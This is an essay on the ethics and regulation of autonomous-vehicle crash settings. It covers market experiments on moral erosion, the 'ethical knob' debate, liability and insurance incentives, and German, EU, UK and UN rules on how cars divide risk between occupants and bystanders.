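If Sandel is right about corruption, people should behave worse in a market than they do when they decide alone. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in *Morals and Markets* (2013) with 787 participants in Bonn, who could receive money for letting a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the researchers bought and looked after any that participants saved. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. The table shows how many were then willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less:

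| Condition | What participants did | Willing for €10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Chose between €10 and the mouse's life | 45.9% |
| Two-person market | A buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed | 72.2% of sellers |
| Larger market | Seven buyers and nine sellers traded with one another | 75.9% of sellers |

In the larger market the price of a mouse's life fell to about €5, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). The University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), reports the researchers' explanation that traders share the guilt with a partner and, in a big market, can tell themselves that someone else would make the deal if they refused. People buying morally neutral goods have no guilt to share, and their behaviour hardly changed between conditions.

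Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, drew the opposite conclusion. Most shoppers do not bargain; they decide whether to pay a set price, as they do when choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate. By that standard the individual condition was the real market, and it produced more moral restraint than the bargaining did. The objection is especially relevant to cars, because a buyer deciding whether to pay a list price for an ethical setting faces much the same choice as someone deciding alone between €10 and a mouse's life.

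Breyer and Weimann also compared the share of mice that died, which was almost the same in the individual condition (45.9%) and the two-person market (47.7%). Falk and Szech had replied that a trade needs two willing people. If each is willing 45.9% of the time, both should be willing only 21.1% of the time, so 47.7% is far higher than expected. Breyer and Weimann answered that a trade can also happen when one person wants more than €10 and the other will take less, so 21.1% is too low an estimate. Their last criticism, that the conditions differed in several ways at once, proved the most important. People in the individual condition decided only once, for example, while those in the markets played ten rounds.

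Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated trading from repetition. Their participants in Zurich could share 20 Swiss francs, but if they took the money, the researchers would not donate 60 francs to pay for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Some participants bargained with a partner. Others decided alone whether to accept each possible split of the money between themselves and a passive partner. The researchers ran both versions with one round and with ten, and these shares of participants gave up the donation for 10 francs or less at least once:

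| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one round of deciding alone with ten rounds of bargaining reproduces Falk and Szech's result. When the number of rounds is the same, bargaining and deciding alone do not differ significantly. Part of the rise over ten rounds comes from counting each person's least generous round, but when the researchers used each person's median instead, the figure was still about 57% for both bargaining and deciding alone.

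Repetition may matter for cars as well. A buyer chooses a factory setting once every few years, but an owner who can select a driving profile before each trip has hundreds of chances to give in to temptation when running late.

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports 45 experiments on whether competition affects morality, each designed by a different research team, with 18,123 participants in total. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A typical person who didn't compete behaved better than about 53% of those who did, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Results varied widely between designs, and if the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Any single experiment, including the one with the mice, is therefore a weak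 guide to markets in general. However, about half of these designs measured cheating or deception rather than harm to an outsider.

The clearest sign of damage comes from markets in which refusing to trade makes no difference. In most earlier experiments, each person could trade only one unit, so refusing usually prevented a trade. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) let traders exchange as many units as they liked, with each trade cancelling a donation for measles vaccines. When any trader could supply the whole market, 83% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, versus 16% when each could trade only one unit. Moral restraint disappeared completely in the unrestricted market, even when the researchers filled it with people whose earlier choices had shown average concern.

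Yet the participants still judged such trades wrong, about as strongly as people in the other markets did. This is direct evidence that what people do in a market can differ from what they believe is right. Someone inferring their moral views from the volume of trade would have concluded that they did not care about the vaccines.

Carmakers can use the excuse that "someone else will do it" more easily than their customers can. A buyer who rejects a protective car usually leaves one fewer on the road. But any large maker could supply a protective setting to everyone, so a manager can reason that a rival will sell the protective car if their own firm does not. A strong social norm may discourage managers from using this excuse. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports evidence that people rely on it less when there is a clear norm against the act.

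Consumers who say their own purchases make little difference are sometimes partly right. *Understanding markets with socially responsible consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) shows mathematically that when one concerned person buys less of a harmful product, the market's adjustment offsets part of the reduction. Even people who fully count the harm to others will therefore buy too much of the product. This problem should be small for a machine's ethical settings, since one buyer's refusal would hardly change the price of software.

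### Buyers who pay to spare strangers

Some people pay to avoid harming others, even in competitive markets. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market with two versions of a product. The cheaper version harmed people outside the market, while the other cost more to make and reduced that harm. In Switzerland, many consumers and firms kept choosing the less harmful product, and it sold at a higher price.

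This behaviour seems to carry over to ordinary shops. *Fairness in Markets and Market Experiments* (Engelmann, Friedrichsen and Kübler, 2018) found that people who paid more in a laboratory market to raise a worker's wages were also more likely to choose a fair-trade product. So some people do express moral views through some of their purchases.

But even these buyers may make the fair choice less often in a market than they would on their own. Ziegler and colleagues note that consumers in the Swiss study made it about 14 percentage points more often when deciding individually, although the difference was not significant in every analysis. The choice was also easier in the laboratory than it would be in a car showroom, because participants knew exactly what harm the cheap product did and could avoid it by paying more, without giving up any of their own safety.

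The fairer product took nearly half of the Swiss market, according to an interview with Bartling published by the University of Zurich. That might be a good result for a product that people use privately, because everyone who wanted the fair version got it. But if the product affects bystanders, the rest of the market is still harming them.

The fairer product's share was lower in China, but it rose to nearly 50% when participants discussed the product's side effects before trading. *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (Bartling, Valero and colleagues, 2024) found that such discussion generally makes markets more responsible, partly because people learn that others also support the fairer choice. The effect shrank sharply when taking part was optional. This kind of discussion is closer to what Sagoff's citizens do than to ordinary shopping, and car buyers can easily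 skip it.

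## Should owners choose the setting if they bear its cost?

Two philosophers disagreed in *Wired* over whether owners should choose their cars' ethical settings. Lin (2014) argued against it in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, and Millar (2014) argued for it in *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics*. Lawyers and economists have since discussed whether the owner's choice might be more acceptable if the owner had to pay for the harm it does to other people.

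According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, Millar invented the tunnel case described earlier, in which a car must hit either a child or a wall. Millar compares carmakers with doctors, who once made important decisions for their patients and often deceived them, but now need informed consent. When a machine's conduct involves deep moral commitments, Millar suggests treating a failure to get the user's consent as a product defect, for which the manufacturer would be liable.

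The comparison with medicine supports only part of this. A patient who consents to a dangerous operation accepts a risk to their own body, and so does an owner who travels alone and tells the car to hit the wall. But an owner who tells it to hit the child is imposing a risk on someone else, and a patient's consent doesn't allow a doctor to do that. The argument therefore supports letting owners take more risk than an impartial car would give them, but not less. Even then, it covers only the owner, since a passenger may not have agreed to the extra risk.

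Lin begins with the appeal of an adjustable setting. Makers can expect blame whatever they program. A car that swerves away from five people and hits one has killed that person, while a car that stays on course has ignored five people it could have saved. If customers chose, the maker might escape blame, and customers seem to like the idea. In a survey that Lin cites, 44% of respondents wanted a personal setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide. (The figures may come from a poll of a robotics website's readers, so they say little about the public.)

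Lin replies that a setting "merely punts responsibility from manufacturer to customer". An owner who foresaw the harm might even have premeditated it, unlike a driver who swerves in panic. Lin also fears that adjustable settings would invite prejudice, because owners could tell their cars what kinds of people to spare. Makers could avoid this by offering a single control that weighs people inside the car against people outside it, but the objection about blame would remain.

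### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe a control that turns from altruist through impartial to egoist. In the simplest version, an altruistic car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people, an impartial car minimises the number of deaths, and an egoistic car always sacrifices other people to save its passengers.

Because real cars must act on probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with continuous positions from 0 to 1. The position is the weight on a passenger's life, and the remainder is the weight on another person's. At 0.5 the two count equally. At 0.6 the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the ratio w used earlier is 1.5 in the passenger's favor.

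Like the planners described earlier, the car picks the action with the lower weighted risk. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. With the knob at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, staying would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car would still swerve.

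With the knob at an extreme setting such as 0.99, a passenger counts 99 times as much as anyone else. The car would then kill a pedestrian for certain rather than swerve and expose its passenger to a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this. They want each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and they agree with Lin that a manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal choice should share the liability.

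A car with the knob also needs a rule that its owner does not choose, because the knob's position makes no difference when the passenger is not at risk. Suppose the passenger is safe either way, but staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90% risk of death, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% risk. Staying causes 0.9 expected deaths and swerving causes 1.8. A rule that the philosopher Derek Leben based on Rawls's work would still have the car swerve, because the person in most danger would then face a 60% risk instead of a 90% risk. Contissa and colleagues reject that result and would have the car minimise deaths. Someone who did not know which of the four people they would be would have a 22.5% risk if the car stayed on course and a 45% risk if it swerved.

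The legal case for the knob rests on the defence of necessity. This can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a serious and immediate danger, if they did not create the danger, could not otherwise avoid it and acted in proportion to it. The details vary between countries. Contissa and colleagues think it could excuse a human driver who hit several pedestrians to avoid dying. It would not excuse a programmer who made the same choice in advance, because the programmer was never in danger. The knob lets someone whose life is at stake decide, so the defence might apply again.

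The proposal is weakest here because the owner, whose life is at stake in the crash, turns the knob beforehand, when nobody is in immediate danger. Contissa and colleagues answer that the owner anticipated the danger, but Lin thinks the harm may count as premeditated for that same reason. Courts have sometimes rejected the necessity defence even in desperate circumstances. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy, whom they ate to survive.

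Contissa and colleagues note that the owner could have to pay compensation whatever the criminal courts decide. Insurers would presumably charge more for egoistic positions, or offer less cover. Their proposal therefore includes a price, although they don't work out how large it should be.

### Choosing how the car drives

Fatal emergencies are so rare that the knob would never make a difference for most owners. Passengers may have a better claim to choose how the car behaves on an ordinary trip. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends a version of this view in *No Wheel but a Dial* (2022). He rejects the existing arguments for both personal and mandatory ethics settings, but uses them to identify what any good arrangement should achieve. He then proposes passenger settings that would meet those requirements.

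Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, explains why such control might matter. Driving involves many decisions, some of them personal. If software makes them all, designers, engineers or officials end up deciding matters they have no particular right or competence to decide. Fossa's examples include whether a car avoids certain roads for privacy, how much distance it keeps from vulnerable road users and how it behaves at pedestrian crossings.

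These examples differ in who bears the consequences. A detour to protect a passenger's privacy mostly affects the passenger, while the distance the car keeps from a cyclist affects the cyclist at least as much. The passenger has no more right than an engineer to decide how much danger someone else should accept. The European Commission's experts, whose account of autonomy Fossa uses, call human beings "free moral agents", a description that covers cyclists as well as passengers. Passenger autonomy is therefore a good reason to let passengers choose their route and how gently the car accelerates on an empty road, but not how closely it passes people.

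Fossa also finds a conflict within the idea of autonomy. If autonomy means control over driving, it favours cars that share the task with a human. But only cars that need no driver give more freedom to people who can't drive because of a disability or who want to use travel time for something else. Passengers in such a car could exercise control only by setting preferences in advance, and Fossa doubts that this would satisfy the demand for autonomy.

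The philosopher Paul Formosa proposes a compromise between personal and mandatory ethics settings. The law would require a default setting, and users could change it within limits. He draws on research into how the presentation of options affects people's choices. But the default may matter less than he hopes, since the one Gill tried in a survey made no difference.

The limits would protect bystanders whatever owners preferred. With a maximum w below 1.5, for example, every car in the earlier cyclist case would choose the manoeuvre that is safer for the cyclist. A maximum of 1 would fit the medical comparison best, because owners could then add risk only to themselves. But buyers who want more protection than that might keep driving ordinary cars. If the law lets them go above 1, charging them for it could discourage them from doing so lightly.

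### What the choice would cost

Lin mentions an owner who wants the car to minimise her own legal liability and costs. How that car treated a cyclist would depend on how much its owner had to pay for hitting one. If owners paid for all the harm they could expect to do, even a completely selfish owner would have a reason to protect strangers.

Suppose a knob has an impartial and a protective position, with the risks shown below. An insurer charges owners for the expected harm to bystanders, at £2 million per life. Owners value their own safety at the same rate, so they would pay £2 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death.

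| | Impartial | Protective |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants killed per million cars each year | 20 | 15 |
| Bystanders killed per million cars each year | 30 | 45 |
| Yearly premium for harm to bystanders | £60 | £90 |
| Value to the owner of their own risk | £40 | £30 |
| Owner's total cost | £100 | £120 |

Without the premium, the owner would choose the protective position because it gives them extra safety worth £10 a year. With the premium, that safety costs £30, so the owner chooses the impartial position. An owner who still wanted protection could pay the extra £30.

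The same reasoning works for a continuous knob. Let v be the value the owner puts on their own life, in the statistical sense explained earlier, and let V be what they must pay for each bystander's life. The owner wants to minimise

v × (occupant's risk) + V × (bystanders' risk)

Dividing this by V doesn't change which position is best, and gives

(v/V) × (occupant's risk) + (bystanders' risk)

A planner minimises this sum when w equals v/V, so a selfish owner will want that setting. If the legal value of a bystander's life equals the value the owner places on their own, the owner will choose a w of 1 and the car will minimise harm. If the legal value is half that, the owner will choose a w of 2.

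The result thus depends on the value the law places on a life, which no car market sets. In the table, the premium changes the owner's choice only if that value is more than about £667,000. At £500,000, the protective position would cost an extra £7.50 a year and give the owner £10 worth of safety. Courts need not use the same value as government agencies, and they often base compensation for a death on the income the victim's family has lost. An owner might then pay less for endangering pensioners than for endangering bankers, unless the same figure applied to everybody.

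Using a single V for all owners creates a different problem when their incomes differ. An owner rich enough to value their own life at £8 million would gain £40 worth of safety from the protective position and would pay the extra £30. Wealthier people would then legally drive the more dangerous cars. The state could make V rise with the owner's income, as Finland does with its larger speeding fines, but an insurer covering ordinary claims would have no reason to do so.

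Owners may also misjudge what the protective position is worth, as the large sums in the British pricing survey suggest. Someone who thinks protection is worth £2,000 over ten years will still choose it if it adds £300 to their premiums. The premiums would then compensate victims without making anyone safer.

Some insurers already charge differently for automated driving. Actuarial Review's *Autonomous vehicles hit bumps in the road* reports that Lemonade, an American insurer, rewards customers for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving because of "far fewer accidents". The reward depends on who is driving, not on whom the car protects. But an insurer that can tell when the system is on could perhaps also record a knob's setting. It would have to charge by the mile or by the trip, since Contissa and colleagues expect owners to change the setting, for instance when a child is on board.

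It is less clear that owners will pay. According to Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* (2025), insurers are having to write policies that separate the driver's liability from the vehicle's. In Britain, a claims director quoted in Garlick's *Autonomous vehicles are rewriting motor insurance* (2026) expects liability to fall mainly on the technology provider. The provider could pass the cost on to owners, but they would bear the cost of their choice only if the charge varied with the setting. If the provider simply raised the price of every car, owners would pay the same whatever setting they chose and would have no financial reason to consider anyone else.

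### Who should receive the money

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) argues that ordinary liability will fail once all cars drive themselves. In Shavell's main example, two cars crash and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless. Each owner therefore pays the other $25,000 and receives $25,000 for their own loss. Both end up $25,000 worse off, as they would with no liability.

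Owners buy too little safety because each bears only half the cost of a crash. In Shavell's numbers, spending another $1,000 on a car would prevent crashes costing society $1,250 but save its owner only $625, so the owner doesn't spend it. Owners also travel too much, because another 1,000 miles would add $750 in expected crash costs, of which the owner would bear only $375.

Making manufacturers strictly liable gives the same result, because they would pass their payments on to customers through a per-mile fee. The fee would reflect only the other car's $25,000, and customers would be compensated for their own losses. Under a fault-based rule, manufacturers would pay the other side only if their cars were not safe enough. They would meet the standard and pay nothing, so owners would still travel too much. Courts would also struggle to set the standard, such as whether a car's sensors should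 detect black ice.

Shavell's solution is strict liability with damages paid to the state. Each owner would bear their own $25,000 loss and pay another $25,000 to the government, and so would face the full $50,000 cost of the crash. Together they would bear $100,000, twice the harm done. Shavell explains that this would not make them too cautious, because they are strangers who decide separately, and each faces the true cost of a crash. People would buy insurance to cover their own injuries.

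Both cars suffer the same loss in this example, so it leaves out the ethical setting, which changes how the loss is divided. Suppose an owner can choose among three positions, and a crash then has these costs:

| | Protective | Impartial | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the owner's car | $10,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| Loss in the other car | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Owner's cost with no liability | $10,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
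| Owner's cost if each owner compensates the other | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Owner's cost if damages go to the state | $50,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |

With no liability, a selfish owner chooses the protective position. If owners compensate each other, each is repaid for their own losses and pays only for harm to the other car, so an owner loses least by choosing the altruistic position, even though it does the most total harm. Owners lose least by choosing the impartial position only if they pay the state instead. In practice, ordinary liability would not push owners so far towards altruism, because no payment fully makes up for a serious injury and an owner who dies cannot collect one. But the example strengthens Shavell's argument by showing that compensating victims can distort how cars divide harm as well as how much people spend on safety.

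Who receives the owner's payment matters less when the victim is a pedestrian or cyclist. The victim then suffers nearly all the harm, so an owner who compensates them in full already pays for nearly all of it. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well when one side does the harm and the other suffers it, if it also allows for careless victims. The premium in the earlier example could therefore compensate injured cyclists without weakening the owner's incentive.

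Shavell also says that payment to the state could in principle apply to any mix of road users. An injured cyclist would then receive nothing from the car's owner, and might owe the state for damage to the car. This would encourage cyclists to be careful, but it would be hard to defend to someone run over on a crossing. Di and colleagues call the proposal "somewhat unrealistic" even for car owners. It would also give the two owners in a crash a reason to hide the crash, since together they would save $50,000. Shavell expects the cars' electronic records to prevent this, provided the state requires reports from them.

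### How makers and buyers would respond

*Safety, Liability, and Insurance Markets in the Age of Automated Driving* (Vignon and Bahrami, 2024) examines how liability works when companies can change their products and prices. It studies cars that rely partly on equipment built into the road, so a carmaker and an infrastructure company both affect safety. A single company controlling both the cars and the road equipment would take the full cost of accidents into account. If the two companies are separate, customers still get full cover for their losses, but the carmaker considers only part of the cost when deciding how safe to make the car. A suitable liability rule can correct this.

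Vignon and Bahrami also find that traditional insurers can make the roads less safe. Customers don't need these insurers if everyone knows the cost of accidents in advance and contracts can cover every kind of accident. If the amount the companies must pay is capped, customers may still benefit from separate insurance.

These results have little bearing on bystanders, because in the model only automated cars use the road and the losses fall on their owners, who are also the companies' customers.

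Dawid, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment*, look at a period when automated and ordinary cars share the road. When an automated car causes a crash, its maker pays a share of the damage set by the government, and the owner pays the rest. If the government raises the maker's share, the maker invests more in safety but also charges more for its cars, so more people stay in ordinary cars, which are more dangerous.

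How much the maker should pay for accidents depends on how expensive safety improvements are. When they are cheap, the maker has already made most of them, so extra liability mainly drives buyers away. Accidents then increase, and the maker should pay nothing. When improvements are expensive, liability prompts changes that prevent many accidents, and the maker should pay for everything. In between, the maker should pay part. These findings come from simulations with invented numbers, but the main patterns held in nearly all of the 60 checks that Dawid and colleagues ran.

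The division of liability between owners and the maker matters in this model largely because owners do not pay their full share. Some are uninsured, and others could not pay a large claim. Dawid and colleagues note that if owners did pay in full, the car's price would adjust to cancel out any shift of liability between owners and the maker, at least when demand is linear. A charge on the ethical setting could likewise be imposed on either the owner or the maker, as long as it covered the full cost and varied with the setting.

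Charging only automated cars the full premium could backfire. Suppose an ordinary car kills 100 bystanders per million cars each year, compared with 30 or 45 for the automated car in the premium example, depending on its setting. The ordinary car's full premium would be £200, well above the premium for either automated setting. But if the law charged the ordinary driver only £50, the automated car would cost more to insure even though it killed less than half as many people. Shavell sees a related problem in mixed rules, under which drivers of ordinary cars who are liable only when they are at fault will still travel too much.

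### Harm that a price does not cover

A premium based on past claims will be too low if victims cannot prove their cases. Vignon and Bahrami warn that under a fault-based rule, gathering evidence about an automated car and settling the case could take enormous resources. Di and colleagues recommend detailed records of what the car sensed, what it did and its internal state, so that a court can reconstruct a crash. These records would help establish how close the car came to a cyclist, but they may not show whether the ethical setting caused a particular death.

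In the premium example, the protective position raises bystander deaths from 30 to 45 per million cars, so each of the 45 victims had only about a one-in-three chance of surviving under the impartial position. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. If each family had to prove that the setting caused the death, and had no evidence beyond these figures, all 45 would lose and owners would pay nothing for the 15 extra deaths. Strict liability avoids this problem by charging for every death, so the premium rises with the total.

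Many owners also could not pay for a death. By the formula above, an American owner who has no savings and only $25,000 of insurance per injured person, and who values their own life at $10.7 million, would choose a w of 428. That is more extreme than the 0.99 position that Contissa and colleagues doubted any court would accept. Requiring more insurance would help, as would making large companies liable, since they can pay claims that would bankrupt an owner.

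Even if the law solved all these problems and every owner paid the full cost of their setting, owners might still have no right to choose it. In a well-known case from 1910, a ship damaged a Minnesota dock by staying tied to it during a storm. The court held that the crew had acted sensibly but that the ship's owner had to pay $500 for the damage. People may sometimes use another person's property to save their own, provided they pay. It doesn't follow that they may do the same with another person's life, particularly since the person who dies receives nothing.

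Lin, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, has suggested a stricter principle, that whoever introduces a new risk to society should bear the brunt of it. On this view, a car might reasonably put a cyclist's safety ahead of its own occupants'. If an owner pays for a setting that protects the occupants, the cyclist still bears the danger.

A protective setting makes the occupant safer by putting a cyclist in more danger, which is harder to justify than the risk of ordinary driving. All driving endangers other people for the driver's benefit, and most societies accept this if drivers are careful and insured, but on an ordinary trip the danger to a cyclist is only a side effect. Many people might still tolerate a small bias towards passengers if the car's owner paid for it, but few would accept a car that killed a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk, however high the premium.

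## What happens when the state sets the rule?

A law can forbid protective settings, whereas a charge on them leaves them on sale to anyone willing to pay. The most complete law of this kind would be a mandatory ethics setting, but the rules governments have written so far are looser. They set limits and a general level of safety, and makers choose a setting within them.

### The case for a public rule

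Without a law, a carmaker that lowers w, the weight on its passengers' safety, may lose customers to rivals that keep theirs high. A legal maximum binds every carmaker, so none can lose customers to a rival that sets w above the limit.

Lawmakers also answer to people who will never buy the car. A cyclist has no influence over a car dealer, but can vote, object to a draft rule or go to court. And anyone can read a law and argue that it is wrong, whereas Mercedes customers in 2016 had to guess what the company's promise meant.

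Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that European states have a duty to set rules for these dilemmas. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, which may require states to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers they know about. Kirchmair adds that companies and private individuals have no authority to make life-or-death decisions, except in an emergency that threatens their own lives. On this view, a parliament that doesn't regulate these dilemmas leaves the decisions to people who have no right to make them.

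A market failure means that some possible rule would do better than the market, but a real regulator may not adopt that rule. Suppose cars sold without any rule kill 130 people a year, and the best possible rule would cut that to 100. A rule that leads to 110 deaths is still an improvement, but one that leads to 140, perhaps by keeping safer cars off the road, is worse than having no rule.

There are good reasons to worry about that second regulator. Makers know far more about their software than officials do, and supply much of the evidence that officials rely on. They also have more money at stake than any single pedestrian, so they lobby harder. And officials face more blame for approving a car that kills a child than for delaying one that would have saved fifty people, because the child's death would be widely known and nobody could identify the fifty.

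### Germany's attempt

Germany was the first country to regulate self-driving cars comprehensively. Its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and two carmakers' executives. They agreed on 20 rules, several of which concern dilemmas:

- Makers should design cars to drive defensively, so that dilemmas do not arise in the first place.
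- If harm is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people.
- A car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who create risk by travelling must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

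The rule about offsetting looks contradictory, and the commission's members did not fully agree on it. They saw an argument for letting cars minimise the number of victims. When a maker writes the program, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

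It nevertheless refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It allowed a possible exception when several people are already in immediate danger, and called for more research.

The comparison with vaccination depends on everyone's risk falling equally, which may not happen. People who usually travel alone, like Johanna in the earlier example, would gain less than families who travel together, and some might lose.

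The commission also had trouble deciding how a car should treat its passengers. It held that nobody can oblige a car's user to die for others, but that the user must not sacrifice an uninvolved person. It's hard to see how a car that has to hit either a wall or a pedestrian could respect both principles.

Parliament adopted only some of this. In Kirchmair's translation, Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which Germany added in July 2021, requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, it must put human life above everything else. If harm to human life is unavoidable, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

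In June 2022, a government decree added what became known as the "Mercedes rule". If a car can protect its occupants only by endangering people outside, it must not treat those people's safety as less important than its occupants'. But neither the act nor the decree includes the commission's ban on offsetting victims, and neither requires a car to save the greater number of people.

### Two cases under the German rules

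Suppose a car cannot stop in time. It will kill two pedestrians if it stays on course and one if it swerves. Its passenger is safe either way, so the Mercedes rule does not apply.

| Program | Average deaths | Position under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 2 | Not expressly forbidden, but hard to square with the duty to reduce harm |
| Choose at random | 1.5 | The same |
| Hit the smaller group | 1 | Not expressly forbidden, but many German lawyers think the constitution forbids it |
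| Spare whoever is younger | Depends on who is there | Forbidden |

The maker therefore must choose among three programs without clear guidance. The constitutional doubt comes from Germany's guarantee of human dignity. In a 2006 ruling on a law about hijacked aircraft, the Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. Most German legal scholars think the guarantee rules out sacrificing some people to save others in any setting.

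Kirchmair replies that shooting down an aircraft deliberately kills particular passengers, while a car's programmers compare probabilities long before anyone knows who will be in which group. Road users behind a veil of ignorance would choose the program that protects the larger group.

Kirchmair also cites the siege of a Moscow theatre, where the authorities released gas that affected the hostages as well as the terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of gas, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. Kirchmair admits that the parallel is loose, since the gas was also meant to save the hostages it endangered, while the lone pedestrian gains nothing from the swerve. Kirchmair concludes that the Convention probably neither requires nor forbids saving the larger group, but that legislators should decide the matter and give their reasons.

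Suppose a lorry drops its load in front of the car. Hitting the load would give the passenger an 80% risk of death, and swerving onto the pavement would give a pedestrian a 60% risk. The Mercedes rule effectively limits w to 1, since any higher value would give the passenger's risk more weight than the pedestrian's. With w at 1, hitting the load scores 0.8 and swerving scores 0.6, so the car swerves and endangers the pedestrian. With w at 0.5, hitting the load scores only 0.4, so the car hits it and endangers its passenger.

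The Mercedes rule allows both values, though the duty to reduce harm favours the first. The commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people would have favoured the second. The decree is therefore weaker than the principle behind it, because it prevents a maker from favouring its customers but gives pedestrians no special protection for being uninvolved.

If both risks were 80%, the scores would be equal when w is 1, and the maker would need a tie-breaker. A tie-breaker that always saved the passenger would violate the Mercedes rule in practice, even though w was 1.

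### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission (2022) adopted similar limits for fully automated vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426. Cars may not weigh people by personal characteristics or value the lives of people outside the car less than those of people inside. They should also consider how vulnerable other road users are, which could justify extra care around cyclists.

The regulation does not specify whether a car may hit one person to avoid two. As Kirchmair points out, it requires cars to "minimise risks", which lawyers could read as either permitting or forbidding that choice. The expert group that advised the Commission in 2020 had also declined to prescribe an answer, and wanted the public to help find one.

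In ordinary driving, the regulation requires "appropriate distances" from other road users. The manufacturer defines how much remaining risk is acceptable, considering accident data and the performance of careful human drivers, where such data exist. An approval authority checks the result, but the manufacturer writes the first and most detailed proposal.

Britain began by setting a general standard of driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a driver. Ministers must publish safety principles to guide that decision. The principles must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall.

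The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes to set the standard at careful and competent driving and no higher. This is stricter than average driving, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

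The government gives two main reasons for not going higher. Nobody has defined a higher standard that it could measure, and requiring more than international rules do could delay the cars and the lives they save. The second reason is sound only if the delay is long or the extra safety small. Suppose cars at the proposed standard would prevent 200 deaths a year, while cars at a stricter standard would prevent 250 but take two years longer to introduce. By the time the stricter cars arrived, the proposed standard would have prevented 400 deaths, and the stricter one would need eight years to catch up. Starting with the lower standard and raising it after two years would prevent more deaths than either, if the government did raise it.

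A standard for overall safety cannot settle how to divide the risk among road users. The two imaginary carmakers described at the start prevented the same number of deaths, but the second company's cars killed nearly twice as many pedestrians. Under the British proposal, officials would catch some of this difference because they would also judge how a car behaves, and many respondents said careful drivers pay particular attention to vulnerable road users. But two cars could both drive carefully enough to pass and still give cyclists different amounts of room.

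The UK government has drafted ten safety principles for automated vehicles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes that one is explainability. This could help officials find out how a car divides risk. The consultation closed in September. The full system is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

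### The first global rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States. Countries can approve vehicles under one version of the rules, UN Regulation 185, and can build the other, a technical regulation, into their national law. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.

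The rules require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, record data, and keep monitoring their cars on the road. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer presents a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, because the rules don't prescribe fixed tests.

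This leaves manufacturers to work out what a competent and careful driver would do. A proposed guidance text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have them explain how they apply this standard, and does not presume that any one approach is better. One manufacturer might compare its car with a model of an alert driver, and another might use crash statistics. The first method could reveal that a car passes cyclists too closely, while the second might miss the problem until enough cyclists had been hurt to show up in the statistics.

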